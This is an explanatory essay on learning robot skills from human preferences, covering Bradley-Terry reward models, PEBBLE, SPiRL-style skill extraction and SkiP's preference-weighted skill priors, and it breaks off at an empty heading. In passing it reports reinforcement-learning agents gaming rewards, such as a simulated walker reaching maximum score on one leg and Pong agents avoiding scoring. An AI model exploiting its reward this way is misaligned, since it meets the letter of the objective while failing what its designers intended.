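# Learning skills from preferences without a known reward function

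## Preferences, rewards and skills: the basic concepts

Preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) trains a robot or simulated agent from people's judgements of its behaviour. A person watches pairs of short clips and picks the better one in each pair, and a program turns these choices into a training signal. PbRL suits tasks where people can recognise good performance but cannot reduce it to a formula. Newer work combines PbRL with skills, which are short, reusable behaviours, such as gripping a handle, that the agent can put together to complete a longer task.

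*Skill Preferences* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2021) tests SkiP, a method that uses preference labels both to learn skills and to put them to use, on a simulated robot arm in a kitchen. The arm has seven degrees of freedom, six in the arm and one in the gripper, and it has to open the microwave, move the kettle, or do several such jobs in a row. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a real robot scrambling an egg, because it is unclear how anyone would score that task. A person watching can tell at once that the egg is nearly set or that half of it is on the hob, but the score would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and no ordinary sensor has a reading for either.

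### States, actions and rewards

In reinforcement learning an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step it observes a state s (for the kitchen arm, the joint angles and the positions of the door and the kettle) and picks an action a, for instance a speed for each joint. The policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function r(s, a) gives a number to the state and action, and the environment moves on to the next state. The agent's aim is a high return, which is the sum of rewards from the present step onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

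G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. A Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical setting of the field, consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the rewards and the discount factor.

Someone has to supply r, which can be difficult. The simplest reward for the microwave is 1 when the door is open and 0 otherwise. This is easy to write, but an arm that starts out moving at random may never open the door and so never receive a 1. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) notes that such sparse rewards often fail to train an agent at all. A denser reward, which gives partial credit along the way, requires measurements. The paper cites other researchers' use of accelerometers to detect a door opening, thermal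 cameras to detect pouring, and motion capture to track objects. A new task will need a different formula and may need different equipment.

Agents also find ways to collect reward that the designer never intended, which researchers call reward exploitation. Lee and colleagues trained Walker, a simulated two-legged figure, on the hand-written reward of a standard benchmark, and it reached the maximum score while walking on one leg. When they trained it with 200 comparisons from a human trainer instead, it walked on both. This shows that a perfect score doesn't guarantee an acceptable gait. However, the trainers were the researchers themselves and this is a single behaviour, so it is little evidence of how often hand-written rewards go wrong.

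A person can instead show the robot what to do. In imitation learning the agent copies the demonstrations, and in inverse reinforcement learning it infers a reward function from them. Both methods need somebody who can perform the task. Christiano and colleagues point out that this is a poor assumption for a robot with many joints and a very non-human body. People find it easier to judge a behavior than to perform it, and Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores.

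### The training loop

Learning from such comparisons predates its use with neural networks. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) had a robot demonstrate a candidate policy and an expert rank it against others. Their program used the rankings to estimate the return of whole policies and build new candidates. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) showed an expert short runs of two policies from the same starting state and used Bayesian inference to estimate the target policy from the expert's preferences.

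Christiano's team scaled the approach up to simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and to Atari games. Their method, which most later work follows, repeats a series of steps.

1. Collect segments. The current policy acts in the environment, and the program cuts the record into segments, each a sequence of observations and actions lasting one to two seconds.
2. Ask for comparisons. A person watches two segments as video clips and answers that one is better, that they are equally good, or that the two do not compare. The program throws away the pairs that do not compare.
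3. Fit the reward model. A neural network r̂(s, a) learns to give each state and action a number, so that the numbers agree with the answers collected so far.
4. Train the policy. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm maximises the sum of predicted rewards. The improved policy then supplies fresh segments for the next round of questions.

In the 2017 version, these processes run at the same time rather than in strict turns. Collecting new comparisons throughout training is essential. When the researchers collected them all at the start, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and the agent took that part to odd extremes. On Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced very long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

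Clip length is a compromise. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was happening, so the team chose the shortest length at which viewing time grew roughly in line with clip length.

They also tried to choose useful questions by training three reward models on different samples of the answers and asking about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. Disagreement is a crude measure of uncertainty, and on some tasks this method did worse than picking pairs at random.

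### From answers to numbers: the Bradley-Terry model

Fitting the reward model takes a small piece of statistics, because rewards attach to single moments and people's answers concern whole clips. The link is a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write R₁ for the sum of predicted rewards over the first segment and R₂ for the sum over the second. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first is then

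P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Suppose the reward model gives the first clip a total reward of 2 and the second a total of 1. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72, the model predicts a 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%, chance that the person picks the first clip. If the totals are equal, the prediction is 50%, and if the first clip's total is 5 higher, it is over 99%. Chess Elo ratings similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

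The predicted probability that a person prefers one clip to another depends only on the difference between the clips' total rewards. Totals of 12 and 11 give 73%, as do any other totals that differ by 1, so comparisons between clips of equal length cannot fix where zero lies on the reward scale. Christiano's team therefore rescaled the predicted rewards to have an average of zero and a constant spread.

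Training adjusts the network to make the observed answers probable. The quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy loss, summed over all the answers in the database:

L = − Σ [ y₁ log P(1 ≻ 2) + y₂ log P(2 ≻ 1) ]

Here (y₁, y₂) is (1, 0) if the person chose the first clip, (0, 1) if they chose the second, and (½, ½) for a tie. In the example above, choosing the first clip adds −log 0.73, or about 0.31, to the loss, and choosing the second adds −log 0.27, or about 1.31. The second choice also produces a larger correction to the network, because the slope of the loss with respect to the gap R₁ − R₂ has size 0.73 when the answer contradicts the prediction and 0.27 when it agrees.

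The formula assumes that people judge a clip by its total reward, so it does not fit a viewer who looks only at how the clip ends. It also implies that the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap in total reward grows, but tired labellers can make mistakes even when the gap is large. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that any given answer is random. With that correction, the 73% prediction becomes about 71%, and no prediction can exceed 95%.

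On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons per task came close to agents trained on the true reward, though each of these human-labelled results comes from a single run. The contractors who did most of the labelling took three to five seconds per question, and the experiments with human labels took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 comparisons per game. With human labels, the agent never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because clips of that game are confusing.

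### PEBBLE and the relabelling of old data

The 2017 method requires little of people's time but uses the agent's time inefficiently, because its on-policy algorithms learn from fresh experience and then discard it. Lee and colleagues switched to soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that stores past experience in a replay buffer and learns from it many times.

Reusing stored steps creates a problem, because each step carries the reward that the model predicted at the time. A clumsy reach for the kettle may have been stored with a high reward early on, before anyone had given feedback on such movements. After the next batch of answers, the reward model gives the same step a low reward, but the buffer still holds the old one, and the policy would go on learning from it. PEBBLE therefore recalculates the reward of every step in the buffer whenever the reward model changes. This relabelling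 markedly improved results on a task in which a four-legged robot learns to walk.

PEBBLE also has the agent explore without human input before the first question. An untrained agent moves at random, and a person has no basis for preferring one clip of random movement to another. During this exploration phase, the agent's only reward grows with the distance between the current state and its near neighbours among the states already in the buffer, which pushes the agent towards situations it has not yet been in. The clips in the first round of questions then differ in ways that a person can judge.

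In tests where a program answered the comparisons using the true task reward, PEBBLE with 1,400 comparisons performed as well as SAC trained directly on that reward. Lee's team also re-implemented the 2017 method and gave it more feedback, but it still fell short of the same algorithm trained on the true reward. A rougher comparison comes from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, which Christiano's team taught to backflip with 900 comparisons and Lee's team with 50. The researchers did the labelling in both cases, and both papers offer only a video demonstration, so the ratio should not be taken as a measurement.

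### Three meanings of "no known reward function"

Papers in this field describe themselves as working without a reward function, and the phrase covers at least three situations.

"Without a known reward function" usually means that nobody has written a reward function by hand. The agent still trains on one, a reward model that the program has fitted to people's answers. Both the 2017 method and PEBBLE work this way.

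On a stricter reading, "without a known reward function" also excludes a reward model, and the policy learns directly from the preferences. The line between learning a policy directly and fitting a reward function is less sharp than this suggests. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, a 2019 survey by Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, lists the Bayesian method of Wilson and colleagues among those that learn a policy directly. Christiano and colleagues describe the same method as fitting a reward function, where the reward is the distance to an unknown target policy. Both descriptions are defensible because a rule for ranking policies can also be called a reward.

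"Without a known reward function" can also describe the experiment rather than the algorithm, meaning that no reward function exists at all, not even one hidden from the agent. Much of the evidence in this field does not meet that standard, because a simulated teacher gives the labels. In the kitchen experiments of Wang and colleagues, for example, a program standing in for a person computed its preferences from the arm's distance to the state in which the task is complete. The researchers had a score but hid it from the agent. A hidden score is useful because it lets researchers measure success and repeat an experiment many times. The researchers who trained the backflip had no formula for it and could only watch the result and judge. They remark that this is the situation in which their approach would be of practical use.

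An agent can learn about a hidden reward from when an episode ends. In many simulated tasks, the episode ends when the robot falls over, and the agent can learn from this that falling is bad. Christiano's team noticed the problem and removed all such endings from their tests.

These meanings can apply in any combination. For example, a method may use no reward model but still get its preference labels from a program that computes them from a known reward. The claim that the algorithm needs no reward model is then sound, but its ability to learn from people's preferences remains untested.

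### Skills

Everything so far works on single actions, and a kitchen task takes many of them. A skill lets the agent decide less often. In *Controlled Diversity with Preference*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2023) define a skill as a policy π(a | s, z), whose actions depend on a code z as well as on the state. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same definition. The code stays fixed while the skill runs. With one value of z the arm might close its gripper on whatever handle is near, and with another it might pull backwards. The code can be an index, such as a number from 1 to 10, or a list of continuous numbers in which neighbouring codes produce similar movements.

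A single action lasts one time step, while a skill lasts several (ten in SkiP) and can respond to what happens in the meantime because the state is one of its inputs.

An option is a more general idea than a skill. In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) define an option by a policy, a termination condition that gives the probability of stopping in each state, and an initiation set of states in which the option may start. In their example of opening a door, the policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, the termination condition is that the door is open, and the initiation set contains only states in which a door is present. A single action is an option that always stops after one step. Work on skills tends to specify only the policy. In their survey *Discovering Temporal Structure*, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) note that researchers often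 let an option start anywhere and run for a fixed number of steps. Usage varies, though, and in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) a skill is an option that is local and reusable.

A subgoal is a result to bring about, such as "kettle on the left burner", without specifying how. The arm can lift the kettle by its handle or shove it across the hob, and those are two skills with the same subgoal. Some methods use a subgoal as the code z, which is one reason people confuse subgoals with skills. The difference matters for learning from preferences because people often object to the manner and not the result, as when Walker moves forward on one leg.

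Skills reduce the number of decisions an agent has to make. If each skill lasts ten steps, a 300-step task requires only 30 choices. Klissarov and colleagues name three benefits: the agent explores through purposeful sequences of actions rather than erratic single ones, it can trace success or failure back to a few decisions, and it can reuse what it has learned on another task. But skills also make the agent less flexible. In their example, a robot with a ready-made skill for opening doors meets a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle. The rigid skill may fail where a policy that chooses single actions could have found the movement.

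Skill extraction learns a set of skills from recorded behaviour. The program fits a behaviour prior, a model of which action sequences are likely in a given state, and learns codes that represent recurring action patterns. This makes behaviour that is common in the recordings easy for the agent to reproduce, including bad habits.

In skill discovery, the agent learns by trying things out, without recordings or a task reward. A typical method gives the agent a code and rewards it for visiting states from which the code can be recognised, so that different codes come to produce different behaviour. In *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018), simulated robots learned to walk and jump this way. The phrase "without a reward function" in the paper's subtitle refers to a task reward, since the agent does maximise a quantity computed from its own behaviour. But some of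 the behaviours an agent discovers may be unwanted. Hussonnois and colleagues imagine a cooking robot that practises diverse things to do with a kitchen knife, some of which would injure people.

Klissarov and colleagues use "discovery" for both routes and treat recordings as one source of data among others. There is a case for the narrower usage when a person judges the behaviour, because only in discovery do their answers affect what the agent does next. The skills they judge there are still forming, whereas in extraction they judge finished recordings.

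Skill execution is learning which skill to use in which state to do a task. A second policy chooses the code z, π(a | s, z) carries out that skill, and the second policy chooses again when the skill ends. Preferences can guide this stage too, but if the skills stay fixed, preferences can only affect how the agent chooses among the skills it has already extracted or discovered. For example, if no skill or sequence of skills produces the jiggle that opens the stuck door, more comparisons won't help the agent open it.

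## Extracting skills from mixed-quality recordings

The range and quality of extracted skills depend on the recordings. SPiRL, OPAL and PARROT, three methods published in the autumn of 2020, learn from recordings without rewards or labels. Their weakness is that they imitate whatever the recordings contain. SkiP builds on SPiRL and uses human labels to imitate some recordings more closely than others.

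### The kitchen recordings

Most of the experiments below take place in the same simulated kitchen. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) released it in *D4RL*, a collection of tasks and data for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot gather more. A Franka robot arm has to bring a microwave, a kettle, a light, cabinets and an oven into a target arrangement, for example with the microwave and sliding cabinet open, the kettle on the top burner and the light on. Fu and colleagues give the robot nine degrees of freedom, while Wang and colleagues count seven. Nine matches the controls SPiRL uses in this kitchen, which are seven joint speeds and two numbers for the gripper.

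People operated the arm remotely to produce the recordings, which come in three versions. The "complete" dataset contains clean runs through all four target jobs in order. *DIA* (2026), a paper on optimising robot policies, counts 17 of these runs, each about 200 steps long. The "partial" and "mixed" datasets share about 550 recordings of people doing various jobs in various orders, but each has a different set of four target jobs. In the partial version, 17 recordings complete all four. In the mixed version, none do, though 233 complete three, so an agent has to join pieces of different recordings. Papers give different counts for the shared set, from 400 recordings in the SPiRL paper to 601 in SkiP's.

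According to *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2024), 60% of the recordings begin with the microwave, 30% with the kettle and 10% with the bottom burner. When *Learning and Retrieval from Prior Data for Skill-based Imitation Learning* (2022) left out every recording that touches the microwave, 235 of 584 remained. A behaviour prior fitted to this data should therefore assign a probability of about 60% to reaching for the microwave from the starting state, whatever the agent's task.

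### Compressing ten actions into a code

*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skill Priors* (Pertsch, Lee and Lim, 2020) introduced SPiRL, whose settings SkiP reuses. The program cuts the recordings into stretches of, say, ten actions. With nine numbers per action, a stretch is a list of 90 numbers. A variational autoencoder, made up of an encoder network and a decoder network, compresses this list into a code z with ten coordinates. The encoder takes the list and outputs a mean and a spread for each coordinate. The program draws a z from this distribution, and the decoder turns it back into ten actions. Ten numbers can hold little detail, so the networks have to rely on patterns that many recordings share, such as the usual motion of reaching for a handle.

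SPiRL's training loss adds up three terms:

L = Σ (aᵢ − âᵢ)² + β KL( q(z | a) ‖ N(0, I) ) + KL( q(z | a) ‖ p(z | s) )

Here q(z | a) is the encoder's distribution over codes z for a stretch of actions a. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. KL(q ‖ p) is the average of log(q/p) over draws from q, and it is zero when q and p are identical.

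The sum of squares is the reconstruction error, which measures how far the decoder's actions âᵢ are from the recorded actions aᵢ. It is small when z holds enough information to reproduce the movement.

The term with β is a regulariser that pulls the codes towards a standard Gaussian, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every coordinate. Without it, the encoder could place each recording far from the others, and the codes in between would decode to nonsense. For one coordinate with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the divergence is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²), so a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 give about 0.82. Pertsch and colleagues set β to 0.0005 in the kitchen environment, which reduces that contribution to about 0.0004 and makes accurate reconstruction far more important than matching the Gaussian.

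Both of these terms come from an inequality, the evidence lower bound:

log p(a) ≥ E[ log p(a | z) ] − KL( q(z | a) ‖ p(z) )

The left side is the log-probability that the model gives to the recorded actions. Computing it directly would require averaging over every possible code, so the program raises the right side instead. With β at 1, minimising the loss approximates maximum likelihood, the standard method of choosing a model that makes the data most probable. With a smaller β, the inequality is no longer guaranteed to hold, but the aim is the same.

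The last term trains the skill prior p(z | s), a separate network that takes as input only the state at the start of a stretch and predicts which codes the encoder will assign to that stretch. If the gripper already holds the kettle, the skill prior should favour codes for lifting over codes for sweeping. The penalty is severe when the prior gives low probability to a code that occurs in the recordings, so the prior spreads its probability over everything that people did in that state.

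The agent needs both the skills and the prior. When Pertsch and colleagues removed the skill prior, the agent rarely moved anything in the kitchen. When they kept a prior but applied it to single actions, the agent did about as well as one that only copies the data. With both the skills and the prior, it completed four jobs in an order that does not occur in the recordings, although it received a reward of 1 for each finished job.

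SPiRL's decoder produces all ten actions from z alone, so its skills do not react to the state at every step, as a policy π(a | s, z) would. Pertsch and colleagues tried conditioning the decoder on the state and found that later learning became less stable. SkiP's decoder receives the state only at the start of the skill and fixes all ten actions then, so it cannot correct a grasp that misses the handle halfway through.

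In Ajay, Kumar and colleagues' *OPAL* (2020), the decoder sees the current state at every step. OPAL also regularises its codes towards a prior that depends on the first state, whereas SPiRL uses a fixed Gaussian. Ajay and colleagues keep this regularisation weak because, if a single policy produced all the recordings, a model that only maximises likelihood could ignore the code z, and every code would then give the same skill. On the partial kitchen data, an existing offline algorithm succeeded 50% of the time when choosing single actions and 80% when choosing OPAL's ten-step skills. On the mixed data, the figures were 52% and 69%. The gain disappeared when the researchers cut the skills to one step.

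PARROT, from Singh, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Parrot*, models single actions. Its code z lasts one time step, so it learns a behaviour prior but not skills in the sense used here. It replaces the encoder and decoder with one invertible function, a = f(z; s), which gives the probability of a recorded action exactly:

p(a | s) = p( f⁻¹(a; s) ) · | det ∂f⁻¹/∂a |

To calculate how probable an action is, the program inverts f to find the z that produces the action, calculates the probability density of z under a standard Gaussian, and corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around z. Every action has a z, so the agent can in principle still do anything the robot can do. An autoencoder doesn't guarantee this, because its decoder may be unable to produce some movements from any code.

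### Why maximum likelihood copies bad data

Write p̄(a | s) for the behaviour in the recordings and p(a | s) for the model. The average of −log p(a | s) over the recordings, which maximum likelihood minimises, splits into two parts:

average of −log p = H(p̄) + KL( p̄ ‖ p )

H(p̄) is the entropy of the recorded behaviour, a fixed property of the data. The other term is zero when p equals p̄, so the best model reproduces the recordings in their actual proportions. The formula does not depend on whether a movement achieved anything. If half the stretches from some state are smooth reaches and half are random jerks, the ideal model gives half its probability to each.

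Small faults add up when an agent explores. In *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, recordings of the microwave task last about 40 steps, or four ten-step skills. If each skill the agent tries has a 50% chance of coming from the good half of the data, all four will be good in only one of 16 attempts on average.

Noise also uses up the networks' capacity. A ten-number code cannot capture 90 unrelated random numbers, so random stretches keep producing large reconstruction errors, and large squared errors cause the largest corrections. The skill prior also spreads to cover random jerks as well as reaching motions.

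Ajay and colleagues prove an upper bound on the return an agent can lose by acting through extracted skills. The bound grows with ζ, the average distance between the best possible behaviour and that of the policies that produced the recordings, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If half the recordings came from a random policy whose behaviour hardly overlaps with the best, ζ cannot be much below 0.5, and fitting the autoencoder better does not reduce it. The bound is also very loose. With γ = 0.99 and ten-step skills, it exceeds the largest possible loss unless ζ is below about 0.1.

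Lee, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Skill Learning for Robust Skill-based Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect by adding random noise to an expert's actions in the kitchen. With clean data, an agent using SPiRL's skills completed 3.11 of four jobs on average. At the highest noise level, it completed 0.83, and when it used skills for opening the microwave, it failed even to grasp the handle. At the lowest noise level, the average rose to 3.37, which the researchers suggest is because mild noise adds useful variety to the recordings.

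### Labels as weights

In SkiP's extraction phase, the teacher labels one recorded trajectory at a time as preferred (y = 1) or not (y = 0). A classifier P(τ) learns from these labels to predict the probability that any trajectory τ is preferred. It trains on the same cross-entropy loss as a reward model, but uses the label of a single trajectory instead of the answer to a comparison.

These labels mark single trajectories as good or bad, although Wang and colleagues use the term "preference classifier". The teacher compares clips only in the later phase, when the agent learns a task.

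The program then needs a behaviour prior that favours trajectories with a high P without straying far from the data. Give each stretch of behaviour a score ω. The aim is to maximise the average score under p while keeping KL(p ‖ p̄) below a limit δ. Without the limit, the prior would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring movement. Charging a price T for each unit of divergence turns the limit into part of the objective:

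maximise Σ p(a | s) ω − T · KL( p ‖ p̄ )

At the maximum, a small change in any one probability brings no gain. With λ as the multiplier that makes the probabilities add up to 1, this condition reads

ω − T [ log(p/p̄) + 1 ] − λ = 0

and solving for p gives

p(a | s) ∝ p̄(a | s) · exp(ω/T)

Wang and colleagues set ω = log P(τ). Since exp(log P / T) = P^(1/T), the new prior is the recorded behaviour reweighted by P^(1/T) and rescaled. To fit a network to this prior, the program multiplies the autoencoder loss of each stretch by that weight. This step omits the rescaling for each state, so states that appear only in bad recordings have little influence on the networks.

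The temperature T sets how strictly the program separates good recordings from bad. The table compares a trajectory at P = 0.95 with one at P = 0.05. The last column assumes half the data is of each kind.

| T | Weight at P = 0.95 | Weight at P = 0.05 | Ratio | Good share of the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.903 | 0.0025 | 361 to 1 | 99.7% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 to 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.975 | 0.224 | about 4.4 to 1 | 81% |
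| very large | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |

At T = 1, the chance that four skills in a row come from the good half rises from about 6% to 81%. The lowest possible ζ in OPAL's bound falls from about 0.5 to about 0.05.

The derivation does not fix T, but the loss that Wang and colleagues use for training multiplies by P itself, which is the case T = 1. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a trajectory given that the teacher calls it good is proportional to its probability in the data times the probability that the teacher calls it good. So if the classifier's probabilities are accurate, SkiP learns the behaviour prior it would have learned from a dataset containing only recordings marked as good. Setting T = 0.5 corresponds to requiring two independent good marks.

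A very low temperature magnifies small differences between acceptable recordings. Recordings with P = 0.95 and P = 0.6 differ in weight by a factor of 1.6 at T = 1 and by a factor of about 99 at T = 0.1. The program would then learn from the few recordings with the highest P, and classifier errors might have inflated some of those values.

### The extraction experiment

Wang and colleagues mixed 601 expert trajectories from the D4RL kitchen with 601 from a random policy. A simulated teacher labeled 10% of the total, or 120 trajectories, as either structured or noisy.

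For the ablation, which removes one part of a method to see what it contributes, Wang and colleagues extracted skills from the same mixture with and without the weights. Both versions then learned the kitchen tasks from the same kind of comparison feedback, with three runs each. Without the weights, the agent solved none of the six tasks. The researchers conclude that human feedback is essential for extracting skills from mixed-quality data.

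SPiRL's own tests make that conclusion look too strong. Pertsch and colleagues replaced part of the training data for a block-stacking robot with random behaviour, without weighting the data. The average number of stacked blocks fell from 3.5 with clean data to 2.0 with half random data and 1.0 with three quarters. Even with half random data, SPiRL stacked more blocks than the best competing method did with clean data, which averaged 1.5.

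The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the gap. The stacking robot drew on a much larger collection of recordings (37,000 sequences in the main experiment) and received a true reward for each lift and stack. SkiP's agent had to learn its reward from comparisons of its own behaviour. If poor skills produce only aimless clips, the comparisons contain little information about the task, and the reward model becomes less accurate too. Running SkiP's unweighted skills with the true reward would separate these effects. The paper includes a SPiRL agent with the true reward, but that agent also had clean recordings.

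The noise in this experiment is also unusually easy to find. Successive actions of a random policy are typically unrelated, so the arm jitters, and a program could discard the jerkiest recordings without asking anyone. Singh and colleagues used a similar filter for PARROT's data, generating trajectories with randomised scripts and keeping only those that ended in a successful grasp or rearrangement of an object. That filter needs the positions of objects, which a simulator provides but a real kitchen may not, whereas measuring jerkiness needs only the recorded actions. Wang and colleagues do not compare SkiP with either kind of filter, so although their result is good evidence that weighting repairs the skills, it is weak evidence that a person has to supply the weights.

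### Unwanted and missing skills

Human judgement is more useful when the bad recordings are as competent as the good ones. Suppose some operators lift the kettle and others push it across the hob. Both movements are smooth and leave the kettle in the right place, so neither a jerkiness filter nor a check of the final state can distinguish them. A person can, and the classifier can learn the distinction if the recorded states show it. SkiP's mathematics covers this case, but its experiments do not test it.

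Weighting has to offset differences in how common the behaviours are. If 90% of the recordings show the kettle being shoved and 10% show it being lifted, the odds of lifting are 1 to 9. A 19-to-1 weight in favour of lifting raises those odds to 19 to 9, but shoving still makes up 32% of the new prior. At T = 0.5, that share drops to about 2%.

Another problem is that one label covers a whole recording. Many kitchen recordings contain three or four jobs, and an operator may open the microwave perfectly and then mishandle the kettle. Labelling that recording bad counts against both movements. With enough labels, a classifier could learn to associate the bad ones with the kettle, but the 120 labels in SkiP's experiment were only needed to separate human operators from random motion. Labelling shorter pieces would make the fault easier to find but take more of the teacher's time.

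Soft weights also leave some of the bad behaviour in place. An unwanted skill with a 5% share of the prior has a 79% chance of appearing at least once in 30 independent draws. This hardly matters if the skill is a harmless jerk of the arm that a later policy learns to avoid, but if the cooking robot misuses its kitchen knife even once during training, it could injure someone. A hard cutoff, which discards every trajectory below some value of P, would be safer in that case, although it would still keep bad trajectories that the classifier scores too highly.

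Weights cannot supply a skill that nobody recorded. In PARROT, Singh and colleagues trained a prior on grasping alone and gave the agent pick-and-place tasks, and its success rate stayed close to zero. They suspect it failed because recordings of grasping never show the gripper opening. PARROT's invertible function does allow the agent to open the gripper, but with such low probability that the agent may never try it. A prior trained on picking and placing did work well enough for grasping. A missing sequence of skills is much less serious than a missing skill, since the agents in the mixed kitchen can combine four jobs that never appear together in a single recording.

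### Weights from rewards

The exponential weight in SkiP comes from earlier work on imitation. Advantage-weighted regression (2019) copies each recorded action with weight exp(A/T), where the advantage A is the expected return after that action minus the average expected return from the same state. SkiP replaces A with log P and weights sequences of actions instead of single actions.

The two methods treat recoveries differently because the advantage is relative to the state. An action that rescues a slipping kettle has a high advantage even if the rest of the recording is clumsy, and that skill may well be useful to a robot. SkiP will give the action little weight if the classifier gives a low score to the recording as a whole.

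Calculating advantages also requires rewards, which raw recordings seldom have. Singh and colleagues tried a related method, AWAC, on recordings in which every reward was set to zero. It did worse than plain copying followed by reinforcement learning, which they attribute to the missing rewards. If all rewards are zero, all advantages are zero, so every action gets the same weight.

Rewards do not guarantee success with mixed data either. Fu and colleagues tested advantage-weighted regression and several other offline methods on walking and running tasks, with datasets that were half expert and half mediocre behaviour. Except on the one-legged Hopper task, the agents did about as well as they had with the mediocre data alone.

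*Skill-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Acceleration from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (2024) describes ASPiRe, one of SPiRL's successors, which fits a separate skill prior to each dataset and learns how much weight to give each one. This avoids labelling individual recordings, but it helps most when good and bad behaviour are in separate datasets.

SISL (Lee et al., 2025) weights recordings with a formula much like SkiP's. It samples each recording in proportion to exp(Ĝ/T), where Ĝ is the recording's highest predicted return on any training task. In the kitchen, where each finished job earns a reward of 1, a recording with a predicted return of 3 is sampled about 20 times as often as one with a predicted return of 0 at T = 1, close to SkiP's ratio of 19 to 1. Using the highest return prevents the program from discarding a good kettle recording just because the current task is the microwave.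 Sampling all recordings equally made the results worse, as did setting T too low (0.1) or too high (2). The best value in the kitchen was 1.

In these experiments the noise affects every recording, so there are no clean recordings to favour. If a classifier gave all the recordings the same P, SkiP's weights would have no effect. SISL therefore trains an extra policy that tries variations on the recorded movements, and it retrains the skills on the most successful attempts. At the highest noise level, its agent completed 3.48 of four jobs, against 0.81 for SiMPL, an earlier method that also practises on a set of training tasks but keeps its skills fixed. SISL did clearly worse without the extra policy, and also when it learned skills from the original recordings alone.

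SISL fits its return predictions to rewards from the simulator, so it depends on the known reward function that SkiP was designed to do without. The weighting formula needs only a score for each recording. A reward model trained on people's comparisons could provide these scores, since adding a constant to every score multiplies all the weights by the same factor and leaves their proportions unchanged.

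## Executing extracted skills with a reward learned from comparisons

In SkiP's extraction phase, the robot arm learns a set of kitchen skills, but the labels used there don't indicate whether it should open the microwave or move the kettle. In the execution phase, a teacher provides that information by comparing clips of the agent's own behaviour.

### From a skill choice to a policy update

At the start of an episode, the policy observes the state s and draws a code z from π(z | s). The decoder turns s and z into ten actions, and the arm carries them out. The policy then observes the new state s′ and draws another code. Wang and colleagues replace the usual reward model r̂(s, a) with R̂(s, z), which predicts one reward for all ten actions. Each choice of code adds one entry to the replay buffer, containing s, z, the predicted reward and s′.

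At regular intervals, the program picks pairs of segments from the buffer and asks the teacher which is better. It fits the reward model to all the answers so far and then recalculates every reward in the buffer, as PEBBLE does. Soft actor-critic (SAC) next updates two networks. The critic Q(s, z) estimates the return from choosing z in state s, and the actor π(z | s) shifts towards codes with a high Q. Leaving aside a term discussed below, the critic moves its estimate towards the target

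R̂(s, z) + γ Q(s′, z′)

where z′ is the policy's choice in s′. With SPiRL's settings, γ is 0.99 and applies once per skill. A reward 100 time steps away is only ten choices away, so it counts about 90% as much as an immediate one, compared with 37% for an agent that discounts at every time step.

The questions come in batches of 128, one batch every 100,000 steps (presumably time steps, though the paper does not give the unit). The program favors pairs whose predicted answer has high entropy, −P log P − (1 − P) log(1 − P), which is largest at P = ½, where the reward model rates the teacher as equally likely to choose either clip. Lee and colleagues introduced this rule in PEBBLE. On the four-legged robot, choosing pairs by entropy and choosing them by disagreement among several reward models both worked better than choosing at random, but neither helped on the easier Walker and Cheetah tasks.

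SkiP has no counterpart to PEBBLE's exploration phase and may not need one. SPiRL's policy starts as a copy of the skill prior. If SkiP's does too, its first clips should already show the arm reaching and gripping, which gives the teacher behavior to compare.

### Five choices, fifty time steps

A segment in SkiP is a chain of five states and five codes:

(s₀, z₀, s₁₀, z₁₀, s₂₀, z₂₀, s₃₀, z₃₀, s₄₀, z₄₀)

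Because each skill lasts ten steps, the segment spans 50 time steps, slightly longer than a human operator takes to open the microwave in the recordings. One clip can therefore show a whole task.

Methods without skills can also compare clips of this length. *Preference VLM* (2025) presents a method that uses 50-step segments and combines human labels with those of a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text. With ten-step skills, however, the reward model spreads each answer over five rewards per clip instead of the 50 it would use with single actions.

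The drawback is less detail within a skill, because R̂ receives only the starting state and the code, not the states in between. If the arm knocks over the kettle halfway through a reach, a person watching the clip can see it, but R̂ can only learn that this code tends to be a bad choice in that starting state. That is enough in a simulator where the same ten actions from the same state always have the same result. On a real robot, where a grasp sometimes slips, R̂ would learn an average over good and bad outcomes.

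### One comparison, worked through

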